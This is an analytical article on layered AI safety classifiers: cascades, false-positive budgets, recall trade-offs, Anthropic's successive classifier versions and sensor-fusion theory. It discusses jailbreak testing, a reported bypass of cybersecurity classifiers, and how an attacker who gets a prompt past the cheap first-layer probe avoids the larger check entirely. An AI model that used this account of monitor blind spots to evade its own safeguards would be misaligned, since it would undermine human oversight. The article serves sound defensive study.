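In a system that escalates, a false alarm from the first layer uses some compute and adds some delay, but the user still gets an answer unless the second layer also flags the request. The stack refuses only the harmless requests that both layers flag, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than the second layer's alone. The first layer can therefore use a threshold so low that it would cause too many false refusals if that layer blocked requests itself. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first layer flags about 10% of traffic, while the second, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

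*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example of an automated search for software vulnerabilities in which 5% of the candidates are real. The first check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so only 14% of its flags are correct. A second check catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If the two make their errors independently, 57% of the findings that both checks flag are correct. The false-positive rate drops from 30% to 3%, but recall also drops, from 90% to 76.5%.

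The calculation fails if both checks make the same mistakes. According to the paper, two prompts to the same underlying model amount to "one detector with extra latency". With escalation, developers should therefore want the two layers to raise false alarms on different harmless requests, because otherwise the second layer fails to correct the first and the total stays high. Under the any-layer rule, they should want the false alarms to overlap, which keeps the total low. Overlapping misses undermine the any-layer rule but do less harm with escalation, where a request that either layer misses gets through anyway.

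Escalation doesn't always improve accuracy, even when the checks are of different kinds. In *CT0*'s experiments, when one of the two modes was clearly stronger on a task, escalation did worse than that mode alone. It lost 14.2 points on recognising refusals, where the quick verdict was already almost perfect and left little room for improvement.

### What the first layer lets through

If the first layer doesn't flag a harmful request, the second layer never checks it, so the stack's recall can't exceed the first layer's.

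*Escalate or Close* (2026) found that a cheaper first layer can miss many attacks that the second check would catch. It tested a language model called Jev, which sorted web requests into those that needed a closer look and those that didn't. Running Jev on every request would cost a service with ten million requests a day about $93,000 a year. The service could save money by using a cheaper first layer to send Jev only the most suspicious 20% of requests. Jev alone flagged 99% of attacks from a family that was absent from the training data. The system flagged 19% of them with a simple statistical text model as the first layer, and 79% with a small language model. The thresholds kept the whole system's false positive rate at about 5%, so the drop didn't come from a stricter limit on false positives.

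A set of fixed rules worked better as a first layer against the same attacks, and the system with these rules in front flagged 97% of them. But the rules gave a score of zero to 80% of attempts to get around a login, as they did to most harmless traffic, and the system flagged only 29% of those attempts. A developer who had tested only the first family of attacks would have thought that the rules barely reduced protection.

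Attackers can also look for such blind spots. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that putting a probe in front of a large classifier cut compute more than tenfold without significantly worse performance on their test data. In some settings the combination did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the probe removed more of the classifier's false positives than of its correct detections. They caution that these results may not hold against attackers who adapt. An attacker who gets a prompt past the probe avoids the large classifier entirely. The attackers in their data had targeted other models and had no access to the probe.

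Giving the first layer a simpler classification task can make evasion harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first layer for biology detects only whether the content is about biology, and a model that uses more compute then checks whether it is dangerous. Disguising the topic of a request is probably harder than disguising its purpose, though an attacker may still manage it. This design raises q, since ordinary biology questions also go to the second check.

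### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show how much these techniques can reduce the added compute. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first generation, separate input and output classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model they protected. They based the estimate on the cost per token for a sample of real queries and assumed an efficient implementation. The percentage depends on both models, so the same classifiers would add a smaller share to a more expensive model.

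Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first is their own version of that design. The second is the exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In the third, a smaller exchange classifier screens all traffic and escalates to a larger one. The fourth, the production system, replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. When the probe escalates an exchange, its score also counts towards the final decision.

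| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Vulnerabilities and queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

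Escalation explains only part of the drop in compute from 150 to 27.8. A newer classifier and more efficient software reduced compute by a factor of 3 before any escalation, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The cascade's first layer uses roughly a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The formula gives ⅓ + 0.1, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second layer on everything, and the first layer accounts for 77% of that.

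The probe removes nearly all of this larger part. For a comparable pair of open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The production system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so it uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second layer on everything. That is about one eighth of 43%, which matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to compute.

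These numbers also suggest that saving compute is a weak reason to loosen the first layer so that it flags and escalates less. In the two-stage cascade, halving the escalated share would save only about 12% of the compute, because the first classifier would still have to read everything. With a probe in front, it would save about half, but half of 1% is very little to gain in return for letting more attacks past the probe.

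The figures on vulnerabilities are much less certain than those on compute. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. Testers found one in 198,000 queries to the production system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The table is therefore good evidence that the systems using much less compute aren't dramatically weaker, but only weak evidence that the production system is the strongest.

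The tests also differed in the model being protected, which was Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first system, Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much for the first two systems, because the classifiers provide most of the protection, but the classifiers changed as well. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes probably made testers more effective, while the lower rewards for partial success may have reduced the number of attacks they reported. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

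The refusal rates need similar caution. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using 0.38% as the baseline. That figure comes from Sharma and colleagues' earlier paper and is the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations after they added classifiers for chemical weapons. The increase was about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said when it announced the first generation that it was not statistically significant. The drop is 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the old design.

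Refusals rose from 360 per million requests with the two-stage cascade to 500. The probe may be part of the reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, and the production system gives the probe's score slightly more weight than the classifier's. Still, the second check lets through about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe blocked every exchange it now escalates, it would refuse 5.5% of all traffic.

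## How developers have reduced false refusals

Developers can reduce false refusals by moving a layer's threshold, narrowing the rules for what counts as harmful, retraining the classifier, softening what happens after a flag, or exempting users they have vetted. Only moving the threshold is loosening in the strict sense, though people use the word for the others too. The headline of Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for instance, refers to a change Anthropic made by rewriting rules and retraining a classifier. In each case, users notice that more of their requests get a proper answer, but the effects on recall are quite different.

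### What each response does to recall

Raising a threshold doesn't change any request's score, so it can't improve recall. Recall falls by the share of harmful requests that score between the old threshold and the new one.

Narrowing the rules changes which requests count as harmful. Suppose a classifier blocks both searches for software vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. If the developer then allows the searches, letting one through no longer counts as a miss, so measured recall can stay at 90% even though the model answers many requests that the classifier used to block. To find out how much protection the change removes, the developer has to measure both versions of the classifier against the old rules.

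The number of false positives also depends on the rules for what a classifier should block. In its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that it doesn't intend the classifier to block. So a blocked vulnerability search that was a correct flag under the old rules can be a false positive under the new ones.

Retraining gives every request a new score, and it is the only one of the five responses that can, by itself, both cut false positives and raise recall. Sharma and colleagues found that, under a fixed limit on false positives, classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more varied rewordings of it. They also say that specifying what is permitted, as well as what is forbidden, is essential to avoiding over-refusal. A retrained classifier may miss some attacks that the old one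 caught, even if its average recall is higher.

Falling back to a weaker model doesn't change the classifier's recall, because the classifier flags the same requests as before. But an attacker whose request is flagged now gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal, so protection depends on that model's capabilities and safeguards. The fallback lets the developer keep a threshold that flags more requests than users would tolerate if every flag meant a refusal, as with the first layer in escalation.

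Exempting vetted users keeps recall the same for everyone else and gives it up for the people on the list. If a layer catches a share r of harmful requests, and a share e of all harmful requests comes from exempt accounts, overall recall falls to

r(1 − e).

If the classifier had a recall of 90% and a tenth of harmful requests came from exempt accounts, the layer would catch 81% of harmful requests. Vetting is supposed to keep the share from exempt accounts close to zero. Whether it does depends on how well the developer checks applicants and how well approved users protect their accounts, not on the classifier.

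### From refusing 44% of traffic to a public challenge

The first prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized robustness in both its design and its thresholds, and they describe it as impractical. Their updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week and invited the public to try to break it.

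| | First prototype | Updated version and public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions to answer | Ten | Eight |
| Attackers counted | 183 active participants, by invitation | 339 people who passed at least one question |
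| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | An automated grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | None in 113 reports | One |

Cutting refusals may have made the system somewhat easier to break, but the two tests differ too much for the table to show this. The challenge had fewer questions on a narrower subject. Its grader quickly told people whether an answer was detailed enough, which Anthropic notes is much more help than a real attacker would get. The challenge was also open to everyone. The 3,700 hours exclude people who never passed a question; including them brings the total to more than 10,000 hours from almost 14,000 users.

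One universal jailbreak is also too few to establish a difference between the two systems. If such jailbreaks occurred at the same rate per hour against both, the hours in the table imply that a single one would occur in the public challenge a little less than half the time. Three other participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one using a technique Anthropic considered borderline universal, so the updated version was clearly breakable. But the prototype's testers did not have the same grader and eight questions, and they might have broken the prototype too if they had.

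Sharma and colleagues report a better comparison, in which the rules stayed the same. When they applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapons the prototype covered, refusals came to about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. They also ran a random tenth of the testers' old prompts against several systems. These attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own training, 0.5% against the prototype, and even less often against the improved version.

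Raising the thresholds could not have made these attacks succeed less often, so retraining must have contributed. The 1.74% figure reflects all the changes to the method together, including a much longer list of permitted content, recalibrated thresholds and more varied training data. The test also favoured the improved version, because the testers had written their prompts to get around the prototype. Even so, refusals fell 25-fold with no visible loss of protection against the same attacks, which is good evidence that most of the prototype's false refusals added very little protection.

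The further drop from 1.74% to 0.38% probably happened because the rules now covered only chemical weapons. The method was the same, but most harmless questions about viruses or radioactivity that might have set off the classifiers were now out of scope.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of training a competing model on another model's answers. The system sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user when it did. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The system fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

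This 5% counts sessions instead of requests, includes correct flags, and averages over all users, so it is not a false-positive rate. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biology student could see a fallback in nearly every session, while someone who builds websites might never see one. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become much better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research. Much of the increase in false refusals therefore came from broader rules, regardless of the thresholds.

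Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its safeguards might block some benign requests at first and that it was already working on improvements. Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model, and that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

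One safeguard worked without notifying users. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a system card passage about requests related to developing frontier AI models. For these, the system would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations, instead of falling back to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A second article in Fortune (2026) describes a major backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts within hours of the release.

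When a safeguard is hidden, its false positives are harder to find and harder for users to cope with. Someone whose harmless request triggers it gets a worse answer and no explanation, so they have nothing to report. The case would also be missing from Anthropic's count of fallbacks, because no fallback takes place.

### A reported bypass makes the cybersecurity classifier stricter

The first change after Fable 5's launch restricted access to the model instead of loosening its safeguards. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

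The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It judged that the method had bypassed the classifiers only for requests in their safety margin, which are probably harmless. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

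Soon afterwards, Anthropic explained the purpose of the cybersecurity classifiers in *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* (2026). They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also deliberately block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", including searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Secure coding and debugging count as benign, and Anthropic says it does not mean to block them. The additional flags on debugging were therefore false positives by Anthropic's own definition, and it accepted them to stop a technique it considered minor.

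Anthropic also had other reasons to act, because its most capable public model was offline until the matter was settled. The episode shows that developers face pressure over thresholds from public bypasses as well as from users with false refusals. A single public bypass can lead a developer to flag more, even if the bypass does little harm.

### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Users asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework would see far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

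Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving towards the harmful end. A higher threshold would look the same, but Anthropic attributes the move to the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

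If the new classifier still flags every harmful and dual-use request that the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers harmless. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost all of biology. However, Anthropic later described the figure more narrowly. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If many of the original fallbacks were on other subjects, the total could have fallen by less than 85%.

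The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. This probably made false positives less of a problem for users. But people whose harmful requests triggered the classifier also got answers from the newer model, which makes Opus 5's own safeguards more important.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and vetted users

Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier more permissive with Fable 5.1, and said that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from narrower rules, which now allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still led to a fallback.

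Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. The two claims are not equivalent, because Anthropic had meant to block some of the vulnerability searches that Fable 5.1 now allows. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 still had a wide safety margin because of its stronger cybersecurity skills, and its safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. But its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the update seems to have more than reversed the tightening in June.

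Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make these changes. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios describes the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures from early testing, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and about 40% fewer for biology. If nearly all blocks were of these two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

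Multiplying the successive reductions would leave Fable 5.2 with about 16% of the cybersecurity blocks that Fable 5 had before the September update, and about 9% of the biology blocks it had at launch. These figures are rough at best, because Anthropic measured some reductions per session in Claude Code and others across several products, and people may have changed what they ask as the safeguards changed.

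For professionals, exemptions have mattered more than any of these updates. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has offered vetted organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos. Mythos 5 first went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With version 5.1, Anthropic described two routes to access, a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has expanded both.

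The exemptions apply to one subject at a time. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets safeguards designed for professional research, but all the other safeguards stay in place. This limits the damage if the vetting fails, because the biologist's account doesn't also unlock help with cyberattacks. Researchers outside the programme have gained little so far, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. The updates have helped these researchers least, even though their work is the most likely to trigger the biology classifier.

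Anthropic also gives access through a product built for one purpose. Help Net Security notes that business customers can use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities, without joining the cybersecurity programme. Because the product limits what customers can do with the model, Anthropic has less need to vet each of them.

### What the published figures leave out

A large drop in fallbacks provides almost no information about recall, because harmful requests are such a small part of the total. Suppose a classifier causes 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them on harmful requests. After an update, it causes 150 and still catches all 10, a reduction of 85%. If the new classifier instead catches only 5 of the 10 and flags the same harmless requests, it causes 145 fallbacks. The reduction is then 85.5%, even though the classifier misses half the harmful requests it used to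 catch.

Companies rarely publish a classifier's threshold, or its recall before and after a change. Anthropic has disclosed more about Fable 5 than it had to, but it has given numbers only for the error it was reducing at the time. When it tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June, it said the new version blocked over 99% of uses of the reported technique, but not how many more harmless requests it flagged. When it made the biology classifier more permissive in August, it reported the 85% drop in fallbacks but gave no figure for misses, saying only that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

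Anthropic's other evidence on robustness mostly concerns the worst attack anyone found. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's own scale, so the result is compatible with several jailbreaks at the level below. These tests are valuable because a universal jailbreak could do far more damage than scattered misses. But they can't show whether a classifier catches 95% or 80% of ordinary harmful requests, or whether that share changed between versions.

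Readers also can't tell from the figures whether Anthropic made any layer flag less because it had stacked several. Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation look for different things, so their false alarms mostly fall on different requests, and the combined rate is nearly the sum of the individual rates. A biology classifier wouldn't catch a cyberattack that the cybersecurity classifier missed, so making one flag less to leave room for the other would weaken protection in one subject to strengthen it in the other. Anthropic explains its updates by the risks and complaints in each subject and doesn't mention a limit that the classifiers share.

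Shared limits matter more for layers that guard against the same harm, and Sharma and colleagues used them for their updated input and output classifiers. They tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within three limits. The system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer WildChat conversations than the model did without classifiers, at most 5% of single WildChat prompts, and at most 5 percentage points more of OR-Bench. Under limits like these, false alarms from one classifier leave less room for false alarms from the other.

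## What a shared false-positive budget does to protection

Under the any-layer rule, adding a layer to a stack with a fixed false-positive budget means loosening the other layers' thresholds. The new layer is worth having only if it catches more than the others miss as a result.

### Splitting the budget

If N layers raise false alarms independently and each has the rate f, the rate for the stack is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this equal to the budget a and solving for f gives the limit for each layer:

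f = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/N).

At low rates this is almost the same as a/N. A budget of 1% leaves 0.501% each for two layers and 0.201% each for five. Statisticians call the exact formula the Šidák correction and a/N the Bonferroni correction, and use them when they run many tests at once. Using a/N keeps the stack within its budget even if the layers' false alarms aren't independent, because the stack's false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates.

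Other monitoring systems face the same problem. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that combines a failure detector and a failure predictor under the any-layer rule. Each has its own false-alarm limit of α, so the pair's false-alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most 2α. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that detects changes in the traffic reaching a safety classifier. The method runs 50 overlapping tests at a time and gives each a fiftieth of the false-alarm allowance.

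Smaller shares of the budget are also harder to calibrate. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds on 805 harmless instructions, so a 1% false-positive rate allows about eight flagged prompts. A fifth of that is fewer than two prompts, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

### An illustration with two layers

The numbers in the rest of this section come from an invented example, not from measurements of real safeguards. Suppose that each layer's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and that its scores for harmful requests have the same spread but are 3 standard deviations higher on average. Gül and Zoubir (2016), in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*, use the same model with a separation of 1. For a separation of d and a false-positive rate of f, it gives

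miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The term Φ⁻¹(1 − f) is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless score. For a false-positive rate of 1% it is 2.33. The average harmful request scores 3, comfortably above the threshold, and the layer catches 75.0% of harmful requests.

The table shows what happens when the developer adds equally good layers under the any-layer rule, with independent false alarms.

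| Stack | False-positive rate per layer | False-positive rate of the stack | Recall per layer | Recall of the stack if misses are independent | Recall of the stack if all layers miss the same requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer | 1% | 1% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Two layers, not loosened | 1% | 1.99% | 75.0% | 93.7% | 75.0% |
| Two layers, loosened | 0.50% | 1% | 66.5% | 88.8% | 66.5% |
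| Three layers, loosened | 0.33% | 1% | 61.3% | 94.2% | 61.3% |
| Five layers, loosened | 0.20% | 1% | 54.9% | 98.1% | 54.9% |
| Ten layers, loosened | 0.10% | 1% | 46.5% | 99.8% | 46.5% |

Without loosening, recall rises by almost 19 percentage points when the second layer is added, from 75.0% to 93.7%, but the share of harmless requests flagged also doubles, to 1.99%. A single layer with its threshold lowered to flag the same share would catch 82.7% of harmful requests, so about 8 of the 19 points come from the larger false-positive budget rather than the second layer.

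With the total false-positive budget held at 1%, two layers do much better than one if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same requests, the pair catches 66.5%, which is worse than one layer with the whole budget. More layers widen this range. Five layers can catch from 54.9% to 98.1%, depending only on how much their misses overlap.

### How much overlap cancels the gain

The formula for the misses of two layers shows where the gain disappears. If each loosened layer misses a share q of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss q² + ρq(1 − q). A single layer with the whole budget misses a share m. The two are equal when

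ρ = (m − q²) / (q(1 − q)).

In the example, q is 0.335 and m is 0.250, so the break-even correlation is about 0.62. The pair catches more than a single layer does only when the correlation is below that.

With fixed thresholds, correlated misses only reduce the benefit of a second layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. Under a shared false-positive budget, adding the second layer means loosening the first layer's threshold. The first layer then catches less, so the two together can protect less than the first did alone.

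Two layers' misses correlate at 0.62 only if the layers are very similar. If their scores for harmful requests are jointly normal, the scores have to correlate at about 0.83. In most of Karne's pairs, the misses overlap only somewhat more than they would by chance, so this overlap is not enough to show that a second layer does harm.

With more than two layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many harmful requests get past all of them. One simple assumption is that all the layers reach the same verdict on a share w of harmful requests and independent verdicts on the rest. The misses of any two layers then have a correlation of w. The break-even value of w, above which a single layer would do better, falls from 0.62 for two layers to 0.59 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.47 for ten. A larger stack can therefore catch more, but only if its layers overlap less.

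Developers can test a second layer without estimating a correlation. If the first layer has recall R with the whole budget and r with its reduced share, the second layer has to catch more than

(R − r) / (1 − r)

of the harmful requests that the loosened first layer misses. This holds for any distribution of scores. In the example the result is 25%. If loosening cost the first layer only one point of recall, from 75% to 74%, the second would need to catch just 4% of the remaining misses. If it cost 20 points, the second would need to catch 44%.

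### A weak second layer

Independent misses don't help much if the second layer catches very little. Suppose its separation is 1 instead of 3. Its AUROC is then 0.76, mediocre but well above chance, yet at a false-positive rate of 0.5% it catches only 5.8% of harmful requests. If it takes half the budget, the pair catches about 68%, compared with 75% for the strong layer alone using the whole budget.

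The strong layer gains more recall from the same false positives. Giving it the second half of the budget raises its recall by 8.5 percentage points, while giving that half to the weak layer adds 1.9 points. The best uneven split gives the weak layer less than a thousandth of the budget and raises recall by only about 0.002 points over the strong layer alone, so the developer might as well leave the weak layer out. With an even split and independent misses, the second layer needs a separation of about 1.9 to be worth including.

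AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, including ones far too high to use. Two layers with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate.

### When false alarms overlap

The figures so far are for layers whose false alarms are independent. If two layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests always flag the same ones, they flag only 1% together, and the developer doesn't need to loosen either layer. The next table covers the cases in between, for two equally strong layers with a combined false-positive rate of 1%.

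| Correlation between false alarms | False-positive rate per layer | Recall if misses are independent | Recall if misses correlate at 0.5 | Recall if both miss the same requests | Break-even correlation between misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 66.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 91.0% | 80.5% | 70.1% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1% | 93.7% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 1 |

The best result is in the bottom row, where the layers flag the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones. Such a pair may be hard to build, because layers that react to the same words tend to share both false alarms and misses, while layers with nothing in common tend to share neither.

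Whether a second layer helps under the any-layer rule depends on how much the layers' false alarms overlap, how much their misses overlap, and how many harmful requests each layer still catches at a very low false-positive rate. The usual summary figures for individual layers don't include any of these.

### Other ways to combine the same layers

The any-layer rule uses a small false-positive budget poorly because it forces each layer to run at an even lower false-positive rate. If the stack instead blocks a request only when both layers flag it, the false-positive rates multiply. Each layer can then flag 10% of harmless requests while the stack blocks only 1%. At that threshold, each layer catches 95.7% of harmful requests and the stack blocks 91.6%.

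Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, treats these as two cases of a general rule that requires at least k out of n detectors to flag. Here is how the rules compare in the example, with independent layers and a total false-positive rate of 1%:

| Rule | Recall with two layers | Recall with three layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any layer | 88.8% | 94.2% |
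| At least two of three | – | 98.4% |
| All layers | 91.6% | 96.0% |
| Score averaging | 97.2% | 99.8% |

The all-layers rule beats the any-layer rule here because the model assumes normally distributed scores, so a layer catches nearly every attack once the developer accepts a 10% false-positive rate. Real layers may have blind spots that no usable threshold fixes. Suppose each of two layers recognises 60% of attacks with near certainty and gives the other 40% the same scores as harmless requests. If the blind spots are independent, the any-layer rule catches about 84% of attacks and the all-layers rule only about 41%.

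*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly concludes that, with two monitors for a language model, blocking when either flags helps if they miss different things, and blocking only when both flag helps if their false alarms differ. Its experiment only weakly supports the second claim, because one monitor, a hand-written sentence parser, raised no false alarms. Requiring both monitors to flag still caught every case, so the parser alone must have caught every case, and the other monitor added nothing.

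Escalation is a version of the both-must-flag rule, because the second check can block only requests that the first has flagged.

### Why averaging catches the most

A pair of scores has a likelihood ratio of 20 if it is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no rule with the same false-positive budget catches more harmful requests than one that flags the requests with the highest likelihood ratios.

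In the example, a score of x from one layer has a likelihood ratio of e^(3x − 4.5). For two independent layers the ratios multiply to

e^(3(x₁ + x₂) − 9).

This depends only on the sum of the scores, so the optimal rule is to flag requests with a high sum or, equivalently, a high average. At 1%, no rule based on these two scores can beat 97.2%.

The any-layer rule flags some of the wrong requests. With a threshold of 2.57 for each layer, it blocks a request with scores of 2.6 and −0.5, although that pair is about 15 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. It lets through a request that scores 2 on both layers, a pair 20 times as common among harmful requests. Requiring both layers to flag, with a threshold of 1.28 for each, correctly blocks the second request but lets through one with scores of 3.5 and 1, a pair 90 times as common among harmful requests. Averaging the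 two scores correctly allows the first request and blocks the other two.

Averaging also handles overlap better. If the two scores correlate at r among both harmful and harmless requests, their average works like a single layer with a separation of 3√(2/(1 + r)). At a correlation of 0.5, it catches 87.2% of harmful requests. The separation never drops below 3, so in this model the average of two equally strong layers is never worse than one of them.

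Layers that differ in strength need different weights. A plain average of the strong layer and the weak one, with separations of 3 and 1, catches 69.2%, less than the strong layer alone. Weighting the scores 3 to 1, as the likelihood ratio requires, raises this to 79.8%. So even the weak layer helps when it has a small weight in the combined score, although it does harm when it can block requests by itself.

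### What radar engineers worked out

Much of this theory comes from research on sensor networks. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory from one sensor to several. According to Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, radar drove the work that followed, at a time when transferring data was expensive. Each sensor therefore processed its own observations and sent a short summary, often a yes or no, to a central point that made the decision.

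*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews this research and states the budget problem almost as a developer would. The task is to choose the sensors' rules and the rule for combining their outputs so that the whole system misses as little as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms. If the observations are independent, each sensor should apply a threshold to its likelihood ratio, but the best threshold for one sensor depends on the thresholds of the others. Even identical sensors sometimes do best with different thresholds. In the example with normal scores, however, the equal split happens to be best for the any-layer rule.

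Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, showed that the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from detectors with fixed thresholds is a weighted vote. A layer with recall r and false-positive rate f adds log(r/f) to the total if it flags the request and log((1 − r)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The stack flags the request if the total is high enough. A flag from a layer with few false alarms adds a lot to the total, and the lack of a flag from a layer with high recall is strong evidence that the request is harmless.

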